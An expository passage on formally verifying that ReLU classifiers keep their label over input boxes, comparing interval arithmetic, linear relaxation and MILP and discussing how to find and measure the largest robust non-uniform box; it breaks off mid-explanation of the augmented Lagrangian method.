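# Finding the largest input box on which a classifier provably keeps its label

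## Classifiers, input boxes and proofs that a label holds

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and assigns it a label. A slight change to the numbers can change the label, even when a person would see no difference between the images. For an input that the network classifies correctly, we can therefore ask how far each feature can move, with all of them moving at once, while the label provably stays the same. An answer is one interval per feature, and the aim is to make the intervals as wide as the proof permits.

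Label stability is a substitute for correctness, which is much harder to define. The requirement that no small change to a picture changes its label can be stated in one line. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that formally defining when a picture shows a dog is enormously difficult, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need a neural network.

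### Scores, margins and boxes

A classifier with d input features computes a class score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The classifiers considered here are ReLU networks, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(y) = max(0, y) to the result y. If y is positive, the neuron is active and outputs y; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. Every difficulty described below comes from the ReLU's bend at zero, because the rest of the network is linear.

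The *margin* at a point is the score of the original input's class minus the highest score of any other class. The label holds wherever the margin is positive. A *box* around an input x is the set of points whose features lie in given intervals [l₁, u₁], …, [l_d, u_d], each containing the corresponding feature of x. A *uniform box* extends the same distance ε above and below every feature of x, and the literature usually calls it an ε-ball in the maximum norm. In a *non-uniform box*, these distances differ.

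A classifier is *locally robust* on a box if it gives every point in the box the same label as x. This holds exactly when the *worst-case margin*, the smallest margin anywhere in the box, is positive. In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call this margin the *robustness level* and a point that attains it a *weakest point*.

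Testing many points in a box does not prove robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and a uniform box with ε = 0.1 around it. A standard attack, which follows the gradient towards lower margins, ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still labelled the worst point it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a point in the same box that the network labels as a two.

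### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take two features x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two classes. The score of class A is always 2, and the score of class B is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin of class A is therefore

m = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (0, 0), the margin is 2 and the label is A. The box |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b around this input has half-widths a and b.

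The margin never rises as x₁ grows, so a weakest point lies on the right-hand edge, where x₁ = a. Along that edge both neurons are active as long as |x₂| ≤ a. Their sum is then (a + x₂) + (a − x₂) = 2a, whatever x₂ is. If b exceeds a, x₂ can go further, one neuron switches off, and the other reaches a + b. The worst-case margin is thus 2 − max(2a, a + b), and the box is robust exactly when

max(2a, a + b) < 2.

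For a uniform box, a = b = ε, and the condition becomes ε < 1. At ε = 1, the box reaches the point (1, 0), where the two scores tie.

Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a network with thousands of neurons. A *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that every point of a box gets the same label, has to replace it with a mechanical procedure. Verifiers differ in how much precision they lose by doing so.

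### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Gowal and colleagues describe each layer by a centre μ and a radius r for every neuron. A linear layer with weight matrix W and constants c moves the centre to Wμ + c and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the new one. At the output, the lowest score the intervals allow for the input's class minus the highest score they allow for a rival class is a lower bound on the difference between the two scores. If this bound is positive for every rival class, the box is robust. A refinement writes the difference between the two scores as one weighted sum and merges it into the last layer, which tightens the bound a little. The computation takes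 about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network.

On the toy classifier, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−(a + b), a + b]. After ReLU, each interval is [0, a + b]. The upper ends sum to 2(a + b), so the margin is at least 2 − 2(a + b), which is positive only if a + b < 1. For a uniform box that means ε < 0.5, half the true limit. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove that uniform boxes with ε between 0.5 and 1 are robust, although all of them are.

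The loss occurs because x₁ + x₂ reaches a + b only when x₂ = b, while x₁ − x₂ reaches a + b only when x₂ = −b, and no single point satisfies both conditions. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) shows the same conflict in a small network, where the intervals give a neuron an upper bound of 6 that it could reach only if one input were both 1 and −1.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* why interval bounds are generally loose. For two consecutive linear layers, the exact output radius uses |W₂W₁|, which multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign cancel. Interval arithmetic uses |W₂||W₁|, which takes absolute values first and so prevents cancellation. In the toy classifier, the terms that should cancel are +x₂ and −x₂. In their illustrated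 example, the worst-case margin over a box is 0.3, so the box is robust, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −0.6.

How loose the interval bound is depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues included the bound in the training objective and found that the weights adapt until it is fairly tight. Mao and colleagues note that such training lowers accuracy, and it doesn't help someone who has to analyse an existing network.

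### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation recovers many of the lost cancellations, because it bounds each neuron by a straight line in y instead of by two fixed numbers. Suppose that, over the box, a neuron's weighted sum y lies between L and U. If L ≥ 0 the neuron is always active and equals y. If U ≤ 0 it is always zero. These neurons are *stable*, and they are linear on the box, so they need no approximation. An *unstable* neuron has L < 0 < U, and for it the relaxation uses

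αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ U(y − L)/(U − L), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent curve, the point (L, 0) and the point (U, U).

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built the verifier CROWN on such lines. The computation starts at the output and works backwards. Wherever a ReLU occurs with a positive coefficient, its lower line takes its place in the lower bound; wherever the coefficient is negative, the upper line does. At the end only a linear function of the input features remains, and its minimum over a box is immediate: take the lower end of every interval with a positive coefficient and the upper end of every interval with a negative one. (The result is an explicit formula in the ends of the intervals, so an optimiser can also differentiate it with respect to them.)

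The slope α is a free choice. CROWN sets it to 1 if U ≥ |L| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the curve. DeepPoly, another widely used verifier of this family, also picks one of these two lower lines. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, CROWN's adaptive slope raised the average proved ε by 26% over an earlier method that kept the upper and lower lines parallel.

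Back to the toy classifier. Both neurons have L = −(a + b) and U = a + b, so the upper line is (y + a + b)/2. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so only the upper lines matter and α plays no role. Their sum is

(x₁ + x₂ + a + b)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + a + b)/2 = x₁ + a + b.

This time x₂ cancels, so the sum is at most 2a + b and the margin is at least 2 − 2a − b. The relaxation therefore proves that the label holds on every box with 2a + b < 2. For uniform boxes the limit is ε < 2/3, which is better than 0.5 but still a third below the true limit of 1.

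The remaining error here is exactly min(a, b), the smaller of the two half-widths. The relaxation is therefore nearly exact on thin boxes and least accurate on square ones, as some example boxes show. Each entry is a lower bound on the worst-case margin, so a positive entry proves that the classifier keeps its label throughout the box.

| Half-widths (a, b) | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | True worst-case margin |
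|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 1.2) | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The verifier influences the shape of the box as well as its size, because a search that relies on a relaxation will tend towards boxes on which that relaxation is tight.

### Exact encoding with one switch per neuron

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) closes the gap. A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a binary variable t and write z = ReLU(y) as

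z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ U·t, z ≤ y − L(1 − t), t ∈ {0, 1}.

With t = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ y, which together with z ≥ y gives z = y. With t = 0, the inequality z ≤ U·t becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ y then restricts y to values at or below zero. The variable t thus encodes exactly whether the neuron is active or inactive, and stable neurons don't need it. For each rival class, a solver minimises the label's score minus the rival's score over the box. The smallest of these minima is the worst-case margin, and the point where it occurs is a weakest point.

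The toy classifier has two ReLU neurons, each either on or off, which gives four cases. If both are on, the sum of the ReLUs is 2x₁, which is at most 2a. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is at most a + b. If both are off, the sum is zero. The solver finds the maximum, max(2a, a + b), which gives the exact condition for the label to hold, and proves that the label holds on every uniform box with ε < 1.

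MILP turns into linear relaxation if t may take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. The problem is then an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve, and Liao and colleagues prove that the permitted pairs (y, z) form exactly the triangle between the upper line and the lower lines 0 and y. The error comes from fractional values of t. For example, at the corner (ε, ε) of a uniform box, the second neuron of the toy classifier has y = 0 and should output 0, but with t = 1/2 it may output ε.

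### Sound, complete, and why exactness is expensive

A verifier is *sound* if every box it declares robust is robust. Interval arithmetic, linear relaxation and MILP are all sound. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it also settles every box, with either a proof or a *counterexample*, which is a point in the box with another label. MILP is complete, while interval arithmetic and CROWN are *incomplete* because they may return "unknown", in which case the box may or may not be robust. As Tjeng and colleagues remark, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Giving it more time, however, lets it settle more boxes.

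A proof that a label holds applies to a mathematical model of the network, and the deployed program may differ from that model. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) list the usual differences in *TorchLean*. Most verifiers model the network in real arithmetic, but it runs in floating-point arithmetic with rounding, and earlier work has exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims. The verifier also typically receives an exported copy of the network, which can differ from the original in details such as padding. TorchLean defines the network in the proof assistant Lean and checks interval and CROWN-style bounds against that definition.

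No known encoding makes complete verification fast in every case. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ settings of the switches, and the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would do the same for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in an earlier proof of this and gave a careful one in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some input meets given conditions while its output meets others. Looking for a counterexample in a box is a problem of this type.

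The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and must set the variables to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true item. The network gets one input per variable, ranging over [0, 1]. Small groups of neurons compute negation and "at least one of these is 1", and the output counts the satisfied clauses. What could go wrong is an input such as 0.3, which is neither true nor false. A further group of neurons therefore computes

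ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Demand that this value be zero for every variable and that the count equal the number of clauses, and any input that meets the demand solves the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

A low input dimension does not make the problem easy either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and constructs a network that outputs zero on some number of this form exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

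Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to determining which neurons are on and which are off. Once these states are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The full problem can therefore also be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and verification is often easier in practice, though how much easier varies. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because most of those neurons were stable over the boxes they tested. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and proved that the label holds for all the others. Most of today's complete verifiers use *branch and bound*. They fix one neuron as on and then as off, compute fast bounds for both cases, discard any case in which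 the bounds exclude a counterexample, and split the remaining cases again.

This works well up to a point, then fails abruptly. The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of the previous four annual verification competitions, on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs that was trained without regard for verification. At ε = 0.026, it proved 33% of the images robust with a limit of 10 seconds and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. About half the images stayed undecided. No images stayed undecided for a network with over 100,000 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, but that network classified only 29% of its images correctly.

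### Finding the largest uniform box, and what changes when every side is free

A uniform box has a single unknown, ε. If the box for some ε is robust, every smaller box is too, because it lies inside the larger one. So there is one threshold, and binary search can find it. The search keeps one value of ε with a proof and a larger one without. It repeatedly tests the midpoint, which replaces the smaller value if the proof succeeds and the larger value if it fails. Ten tests narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

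For the toy classifier, the search starts with ε between 0 and 2. An exact verifier rejects ε = 1 because of the tie at (1, 0), then proves 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Interval arithmetic fails at 1 and again at 0.5, where its bound is exactly zero, then proves 0.25, 0.375 and so on towards 0.5. Both searches return a value with a valid proof. A complete verifier also gives a counterexample at the upper end, so the true threshold lies between the two ends, whereas an incomplete verifier's upper end is only the smallest ε tried at which the proof failed. Zhang and colleagues use the same search for CROWN. They have no direct formula for the best ε because the lines depend on L and U, which change with ε.

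Finding even one unknown, ε, can take a complete verifier a long time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran the search on 1,000 MNIST images with a precision of 0.001, and it finished within the time limit for 160 of them. Reusing dead ends from tests at larger ε to speed up tests at smaller ε raised the number to 185. Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest misclassified point within a factor of about ln n, where n grows with the size of the problem.

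A uniform box also leaves out inputs that could safely be included. As Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen stress, the nearest point with another label fixes ε for all features in all directions. In the toy classifier, decreasing x₁ never lowers the margin, so the left side of the box could move out to −2, the edge of the domain, without taking in a point with another label. The uniform box keeps that side above −1 because the label changes on the right.

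Letting every side move independently means 2d unknowns instead of one. For an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 1,568 unknowns. Even with only ten candidate positions per side, there are 10¹⁵⁶⁸ possible boxes, each needing a call to the verifier. Free sides also make it harder to fix a box when its proof fails. The only remedy for a uniform box is a smaller ε, but with free sides, the failure alone does not show which side to move. For example, the toy box with a = 0.9 and b = 1.3 is not robust, since a + b = 2.2, and reducing either a to 0.69 or b to 1.09 makes it robust.

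Binary search on one side at a time produces a robust box, but which box depends on the order. Widening x₁ first, with x₂ fixed at 0, brings a almost to 1, after which b can also go almost to 1. Widening x₂ first brings b almost to 2, which leaves almost no room for a. Other robust boxes lie between these extremes, such as (0.5, 1.49) and (0.1, 1.89), and none of them contains another.

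## What it means for a box to be the largest

The toy boxes (0.5, 1.49) and (0.1, 1.89) are both robust and neither contains the other, so calling one larger requires a size measure, such as area. A robust box is *maximal* if moving any of its sides outwards would include a point with another label, whatever the size measure. A robust box is *largest* if no other robust box has a greater size under the stated measure. If the measure increases whenever a side moves outwards, every largest box is also maximal, because otherwise moving a side would give a larger robust box. A maximal box is not necessarily largest.

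### Many maximal boxes, one largest

If the input need not be at the centre, every maximal box around (0, 0) in the toy classifier has the form

[−2, a] × [−(2 − a), 2 − a], with a between 0 and 1.

The left side is at the edge of the domain, because decreasing x₁ never lowers the margin. The scores tie at the two right-hand corners, so the top, bottom and right sides can't move outward. Strictly, a robust box must end just short of a tie, but the areas below ignore this gap. The area is (2 + a) · 2(2 − a) = 8 − 2a², which rises from 6 at a = 1 to 8 at a = 0. All these boxes are maximal, but only the one with a = 0 has the largest area.

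There are many maximal boxes here because both features share the same margin, so widening the box in one feature leaves less room in the other. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without this tradeoff. A classifier predicts a high risk of disease if age is at least 60 and weight is at least 80. Ages range from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150. For a patient of age 65 and weight 85, the only maximal box is [60, 80] × [80, 150], so it is also the largest under any sensible measure.

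Checking that a box is maximal is fairly easy. Every box inside a robust box is also robust, so if a larger robust box contained this one, at least one side could be moved outwards on its own without changing the label. It is therefore enough to try the 2d sides one at a time. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) accordingly defines a maximal box as one where no feature can take in further values without breaking the guarantee. Showing that a box is the largest, however, requires ruling out every robust box of greater size, wherever its sides are. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that finding a largest box is NP-hard in general.

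Izza and colleagues compared the size of the largest box with that of an ordinary maximal box for the same input. They used classifiers built from decision trees, which compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds. Each side of the box therefore has only finitely many positions worth trying, and a solver can find the largest box exactly. They trained random forests on 12 datasets with at most 21 features and tested 25 inputs from each. Depending on the dataset, the largest box covered on average between 1.02 and 10.7 times as much of the input space as the maximal box. For one input the factor was about 6,350, and for one input to a different kind of tree classifier it was over 98,000. Finding a maximal box took less than a second on average, and finding the largest took up to about three minutes. A neural network has no list of thresholds to search, so these figures show only that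 the gap can be wide.

### When the input is on the edge of its own box

The largest box in the toy classifier is [−2, 0] × [−2, 2], and the input (0, 0) lies on its right edge, so the guarantee does not cover even x₁ = 0.01. Someone who wants to know whether a small measurement error could change the label would be better off with a slightly smaller box that extends past the input on the right. Moving the right side to 0.1 makes the x₁ interval 5% longer and the x₂ interval 5% shorter, which leaves 99.75% of the area. Moving it to 0.5 leaves almost 94%.

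For other purposes the edge is a reasonable place for the input. Dandl and colleagues use boxes to explain decisions. Their example is a 22-year-old bank customer who asks for €4,000 and whom a model rates as a moderate risk. Her box includes ages from 19 to 22 and amounts from €4,000 to €5,389, along with ranges for seven other features. It supports statements such as "even if you had asked for €5,000, the rating would be the same". It does not cover her next birthday, although changing her age alone would leave the rating as it is up to age 75. (Dandl and colleagues check their boxes on sample points, so these ranges come without a proof.)

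A user who needs room on every side of the input can require a minimum distance to each side of the box, or maximise the product of these distances instead of the product of the widths. In the toy classifier, the product of the distances is 2 · a · (2 − a)², which is highest at a = 2/3. The resulting box, [−2, 2/3] × [−4/3, 4/3], has an area of 7.1 and leaves room in all four directions.

### Measures of size

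Let sᵢ = uᵢ − lᵢ be the width of the interval for feature i. The literature uses these measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Volume | s₁ · s₂ · … · s_d |
| Sum of logarithms | log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log s_d |
| Geometric mean width | (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_d)^(1/d) |
| Sum of widths (L1 norm) | s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d |
| L2 norm | √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²) |
| Number of distinct inputs | n₁ · n₂ · … · n_d, where nᵢ is the number of possible values in interval i |

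Volume, the sum of the logarithms of the widths, and the geometric mean width always rank boxes in the same order, so the choice among them is a matter of convenience. A box that allows each of 784 pixels a width of 0.03 has a volume of about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁴, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, as it does anything much below 10⁻³²⁴. Optimisers work with the sum of logarithms because it stays within range, at about −2,749 for the same box.

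Ratios of volumes are just as hard to interpret, because an extra 5% of width on each of 784 pixels multiplies the volume by 1.05⁷⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) therefore reports geometric means. For a network that classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, its non-uniform boxes have a mean half-width of 0.0141, which is 5% more than the 0.0134 for uniform boxes. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) reports a mean 1.33 times that of an earlier method and adds that the volume is 1.33⁷⁸⁴ times as large. That factor, about 10⁹⁷, corresponds to only a third more width per pixel. Likewise, the volume ratio of 10.7 for tree classifiers, over the six features of that dataset, corresponds to about 48% more width per feature.

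Volume can also grow without any new input coming in. Pixels in ordinary grey images have only 256 brightness levels, and on the scale from −1 to 1 that Liu and colleagues use, neighbouring levels are 0.0078 apart. A half-width of 0.0134 lets a pixel move one level up or down, and so does a half-width of 0.0141. Going from one to the other on all 784 pixels multiplies the volume by more than 10¹⁷ and adds not a single image. (In a real non-uniform box the widths differ between pixels, so the number of images does change.)

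Counting distinct inputs avoids this problem, but the counts are enormous too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) constructs boxes in which the network misclassifies every image, and reports some with about 10⁵⁷³ images for a CIFAR-10 network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so that is about 1.5 possible values per number.

Units also cause difficulty, though not for pixels, which all have the same scale. In the bank example, the age interval is 3 years long and the amount interval is 1,389 euros. Their sum is 1,392, nearly all of it from the amount, so age would have little effect on a search that maximises the sum. Expressing the amount in thousands of euros would change which box has the largest sum. Volume avoids this problem because a change of unit multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor. Dividing each width by the feature's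 full range also solves it, and gives about 5% for the age interval and 8% for the amount. Izza and colleagues multiply such fractions together, using the range found in the training data where a feature has no natural limits.

Some measures are based on data instead of space. Izza and colleagues also consider the share of training inputs whose value falls in the interval for each feature, and multiply these shares. Dandl and colleagues use the share of data points that lie in the box on all features at once, which they call *coverage*. The two measures can differ widely when features are correlated. For example, if a box spans the heights of the tallest 40% of people and the weights of the lightest 40%, the product of the shares is 16%, but the box may contain hardly anyone. Extending a box into a region without data adds nothing to its coverage, so a box with the highest coverage on a finite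 dataset need not be maximal.

### How the measure determines the shape

A linear margin shows how strongly the answer depends on the measure. Take

m = 2 − x₁ − 4x₂

with the input at (0, 0), where the margin is 2, and consider symmetric boxes with half-widths ε₁ and ε₂. The weakest point is the corner (ε₁, ε₂), and the worst-case margin is 2 − ε₁ − 4ε₂. Up to a tie, then, the label holds as long as ε₁ + 4ε₂ ≤ 2. The table compares the best uniform box with the boxes that maximise volume and the sum of widths.

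| Box | (ε₁, ε₂) | Area | Sum of widths | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest uniform box | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| Highest volume | (1, 0.25) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Highest sum of widths | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The volume result follows from a short argument that works for any number of features. Let M be the margin at the input and wᵢ the weight of feature i. At the weakest point, feature i uses up an amount pᵢ = |wᵢ|εᵢ of the margin, and these amounts can add up to M at most. The product of the half-widths is the product of the pᵢ divided by the product of the |wᵢ|. The weights are fixed, so the task is to make the product of the pᵢ as large as possible while their sum is M. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is highest when the numbers are equal. Hence pᵢ = M/d for every feature, and

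εᵢ = M / (d · |wᵢ|).

In the example this gives 2/(2 · 1) = 1 and 2/(2 · 4) = 0.25. Maximising volume gives every feature an equal share of the margin, so if the score is four times as sensitive to one feature as to another, the first gets a quarter of the second's width. The input affects only M, which scales the whole box. As Liu and colleagues point out, the largest boxes for a classifier with a linear boundary therefore have the same shape around every input.

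The formula also gives the gain over a uniform box, for which ε = M/(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The geometric mean width grows by a factor equal to the arithmetic mean of the |wᵢ| divided by their geometric mean, here 2.5/2 = 1.25. If the score is equally sensitive to all features, the factor is 1, so letting the half-widths differ gains nothing.

Maximising the sum of widths instead gives the box (2, 0). A unit of ε₂ uses four times as much margin as a unit of ε₁ but adds the same amount to the sum, so all the margin goes to x₁. Maximising the L2 norm gives the same box, because squaring favours concentrating the width in one input even more. This box is a line segment, so it proves that the label holds when x₁ moves by up to 2 in either direction, but only if x₂ does not change at all.

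Limits on the features reduce this effect. If x₁ can move by at most 1.2, the sum is highest at (1.2, 0.2), where the area is 0.96, close to the best possible. With many features, the sum is highest when each feature in turn, starting with the smallest weight, gets as much room as its limit allows until the margin runs out. Dimitrov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real images, where a few pixels end up with a single permitted value while most keep a wide range. They accept this for pixels because a sum of widths is linear and so quick to optimise. For boxes over a few geometric parameters, such as rotation angle, they instead maximise the logarithm of the volume, which they found works better because it gives more even ranges.

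Papers measure box size differently, so their figures need converting before they can be compared. Liu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the half-widths, Li and colleagues report the geometric mean of the full widths, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report the average of the full widths. For a box with half-widths 1 and 0.25, these figures are 0.5, 1 and 1.25.

### Symmetric and asymmetric boxes

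For each feature, a symmetric box has one unknown half-width, and an asymmetric box has two unknown ends. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single feature between 0 and 1 whose label changes at 0.5. For the input 0.3, the symmetric interval is [0.1, 0.5], because it can extend only 0.2 to the right before the label changes and must extend the same distance to the left. The asymmetric interval is [0, 0.5].

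Asymmetry makes all the difference in the toy classifier. Among symmetric boxes with half-widths a and b = 2 − a, the area is 4a(2 − a), which is highest at a = 1. That box is the uniform one, with an area of 4, so separate half-widths gain nothing. Once the input may lie off-centre, the left side can move out to −2 at no cost, and the largest area doubles to 8. The average width rises from 2 to 3. (All the maximal symmetric boxes have an average width of exactly 2, so this measure cannot even rank them.)

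Without limits on the input domain, there may be no largest asymmetric box. With a linear margin, each feature has a direction in which it can move forever without lowering the margin. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every number above 100 as large. Around the input 101, the interval can extend by 1 to the left and without limit to the right. They argue that this describes the classifier better than the symmetric interval from 100 to 102. It does, but the interval is infinitely wide, so there is no maximum width. With an upper limit of, say, 1,000, the largest interval runs from 100 to 1,000.

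In images, the limits are the darkest and brightest possible pixel values, and many pixels start at one of them. A black pixel is always at the lower end of its interval within the domain. Unlike the edge position in the toy classifier, this is harmless, because the pixel cannot get darker. A symmetric interval around a black pixel has half its width below black, where no image exists. If the size measure counts this half, it overstates how many images the box contains.

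### Two formal statements of the problem

Liu and colleagues look for a symmetric box with the highest volume. Their problem is to choose half-widths ε₁, …, ε_d so as to

minimise −(log ε₁ + … + log ε_d)

subject to: at every point of the box, the score of the input's class exceeds every other score by at least δ.

Here δ is a small positive constant. It removes the difficulty with ties, because a side can now stop exactly where the margin equals δ. Li and colleagues keep this form but give each feature separate distances to the left and right, and take the logarithm of their sum, which is the box's full width along that feature.

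Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen allow asymmetric boxes from the start. Given a correctly classified input x, they ask for intervals with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i such that

1. the box is robust,
2. no box that extends it is robust, and
3. among all boxes that meet these two conditions, it has the highest value of a chosen norm of the widths, such as L1 or L2.

A side at the limit of its domain counts as fully extended. Their experiments use the L1 norm, the sum of widths.

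The two problems can have different solutions for the same network. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the volume problem never returns a box with zero width in any feature, while the L1 problem may. Liu and colleagues' volume problem does not include the domain limits, so its symmetric boxes can extend past them. The L1 problem requires only that the box contain the input x, so x can lie on the box's edge.

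Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's second condition, that the box be maximal, would be redundant for an exact solution, because a box with the highest sum of widths is always maximal. The condition matters because practical searches do not reach the exact solution. Liu and colleagues replace the condition on the scores with bounds from a relaxation, so their boxes are robust but may end before reaching any point with another label. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that their search ends in a maximal box under certain conditions, but they do not prove that it finds the largest one.

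In a two-dimensional example, each feature lies between −1 and 1. For the input (0.075, 0.93), the search returns the box [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1]. The first feature can rise by 0.803 but fall by only 0.01, so the input is almost on the edge of the box. The second feature's upper bound is at the domain limit, and moving any of the other three bounds outwards would include a point with another label. The box is therefore maximal, but a grid search over all the nearby class boundaries found another box with an average width 7% greater.

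## Maximising volume under an approximate proof

In the volume problem of Liu and colleagues, the input's class must beat every rival by at least δ throughout the box. Nobody can check that condition exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so they replace it with one that a fast verifier can check. Let l_c be a proved lower bound on the score of the input's class c over the box, and u_r a proved upper bound on the score of a rival class r. The objective, to minimise −Σ log ε_j, stays the same, and the condition becomes

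l_c − u_r ≥ δ for every rival r.

Every box that meets the new condition also meets the old one, but not the other way round.

### Two bounds for every neuron

The bounds l_c and u_r come from a linear relaxation with parallel lines. For an unstable neuron whose weighted sum y lies between L and U, Liu and colleagues write

ReLU(y) = ky + m, with k = U/(U − L) and m somewhere between 0 and −LU/(U − L).

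The upper and lower lines have the same slope k, and the offset m contains all the uncertainty about the neuron. Substituting this expression layer by layer turns each score into a linear function of the input features and the offsets. The range of every feature and offset is known, so the highest and lowest values of the score can be computed directly.

With a separate slope for the lower line, CROWN proves larger uniform boxes. But Liu and colleagues keep the lines parallel because the computation then needs only one list of matrices instead of CROWN's four, which saves a lot of memory.

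They also run plain interval arithmetic alongside the relaxation and keep the tighter result for each neuron in each layer. This helps because interval arithmetic applies ReLU exactly but ignores how neurons depend on one another, while the relaxation tracks these dependencies but replaces ReLU with a looser approximation.

The toy classifier from the first section shows both effects. On the box |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b, both neurons have slope 1/2, with offsets m₁ and m₂ between 0 and (a + b)/2. The score of class B is therefore x₁ + m₁ + m₂, which lies between −a and 2a + b. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 2a + 2b. The relaxation has the tighter upper end because x₂ cancels, while interval arithmetic has the tighter lower end because a sum of ReLUs can't be negative. Combining them gives [0, 2a + b]. Only the upper end affects the margin here, but in a deeper network both ends would feed into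 the next layer.

Which bound is tighter depends on the network and the box. Liu and colleagues find that interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds in networks with few layers or very narrow ones, and on large boxes, where replacing ReLU with lines introduces the most error. Its bounds quickly become useless in wide layers. Interval arithmetic also needs far less computation, since it only multiplies matrices by vectors, whereas the relaxation multiplies matrices by matrices for every pair of layers.

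### Which side to move, and by how much

The derivatives of the bounds show which of the 784 half-widths to change. L and U in the first layer are linear in the half-widths. The slopes and offsets are simple formulas in L and U, and the next layer's bounds are sums and products of these. Backpropagation, as used to train networks, therefore gives the derivative of l_c − u_r with respect to every ε_j. The derivative jumps at a few points, for example where a neuron changes from stable to unstable or where the two bounds tie. The method uses the derivative from one side at these points.

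Any other verifier whose bounds are differentiable with respect to ε could replace this one. Liu and colleagues therefore insist on an explicit formula for the slope. For activation functions other than ReLU, CROWN finds some slopes by numerical search, which gives no formula to differentiate.

In the toy classifier, the proved margin is 2 − 2a − b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are −2 and −1, so widening x₁ reduces the margin twice as fast as widening x₂. By the equal-shares rule from the previous section, the box with the largest volume uses half of the initial margin of 2 on each feature. So 2a = 1 and b = 1, and the half-widths are (0.5, 1).

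### Putting a price on the margin

A real network has no such closed solution, and plain gradient steps on the volume would push the box straight through the constraint. Liu and colleagues use the *augmented Lagrangian method*, a standard technique from the 1960s for optimising under constraints. For each rival r, let

v_r = l_c − u_r − δ,

which must not be negative. A *slack variable* y_r ≥ 0 turns this inequality into the equation v_r = y_r, and the method then minimises

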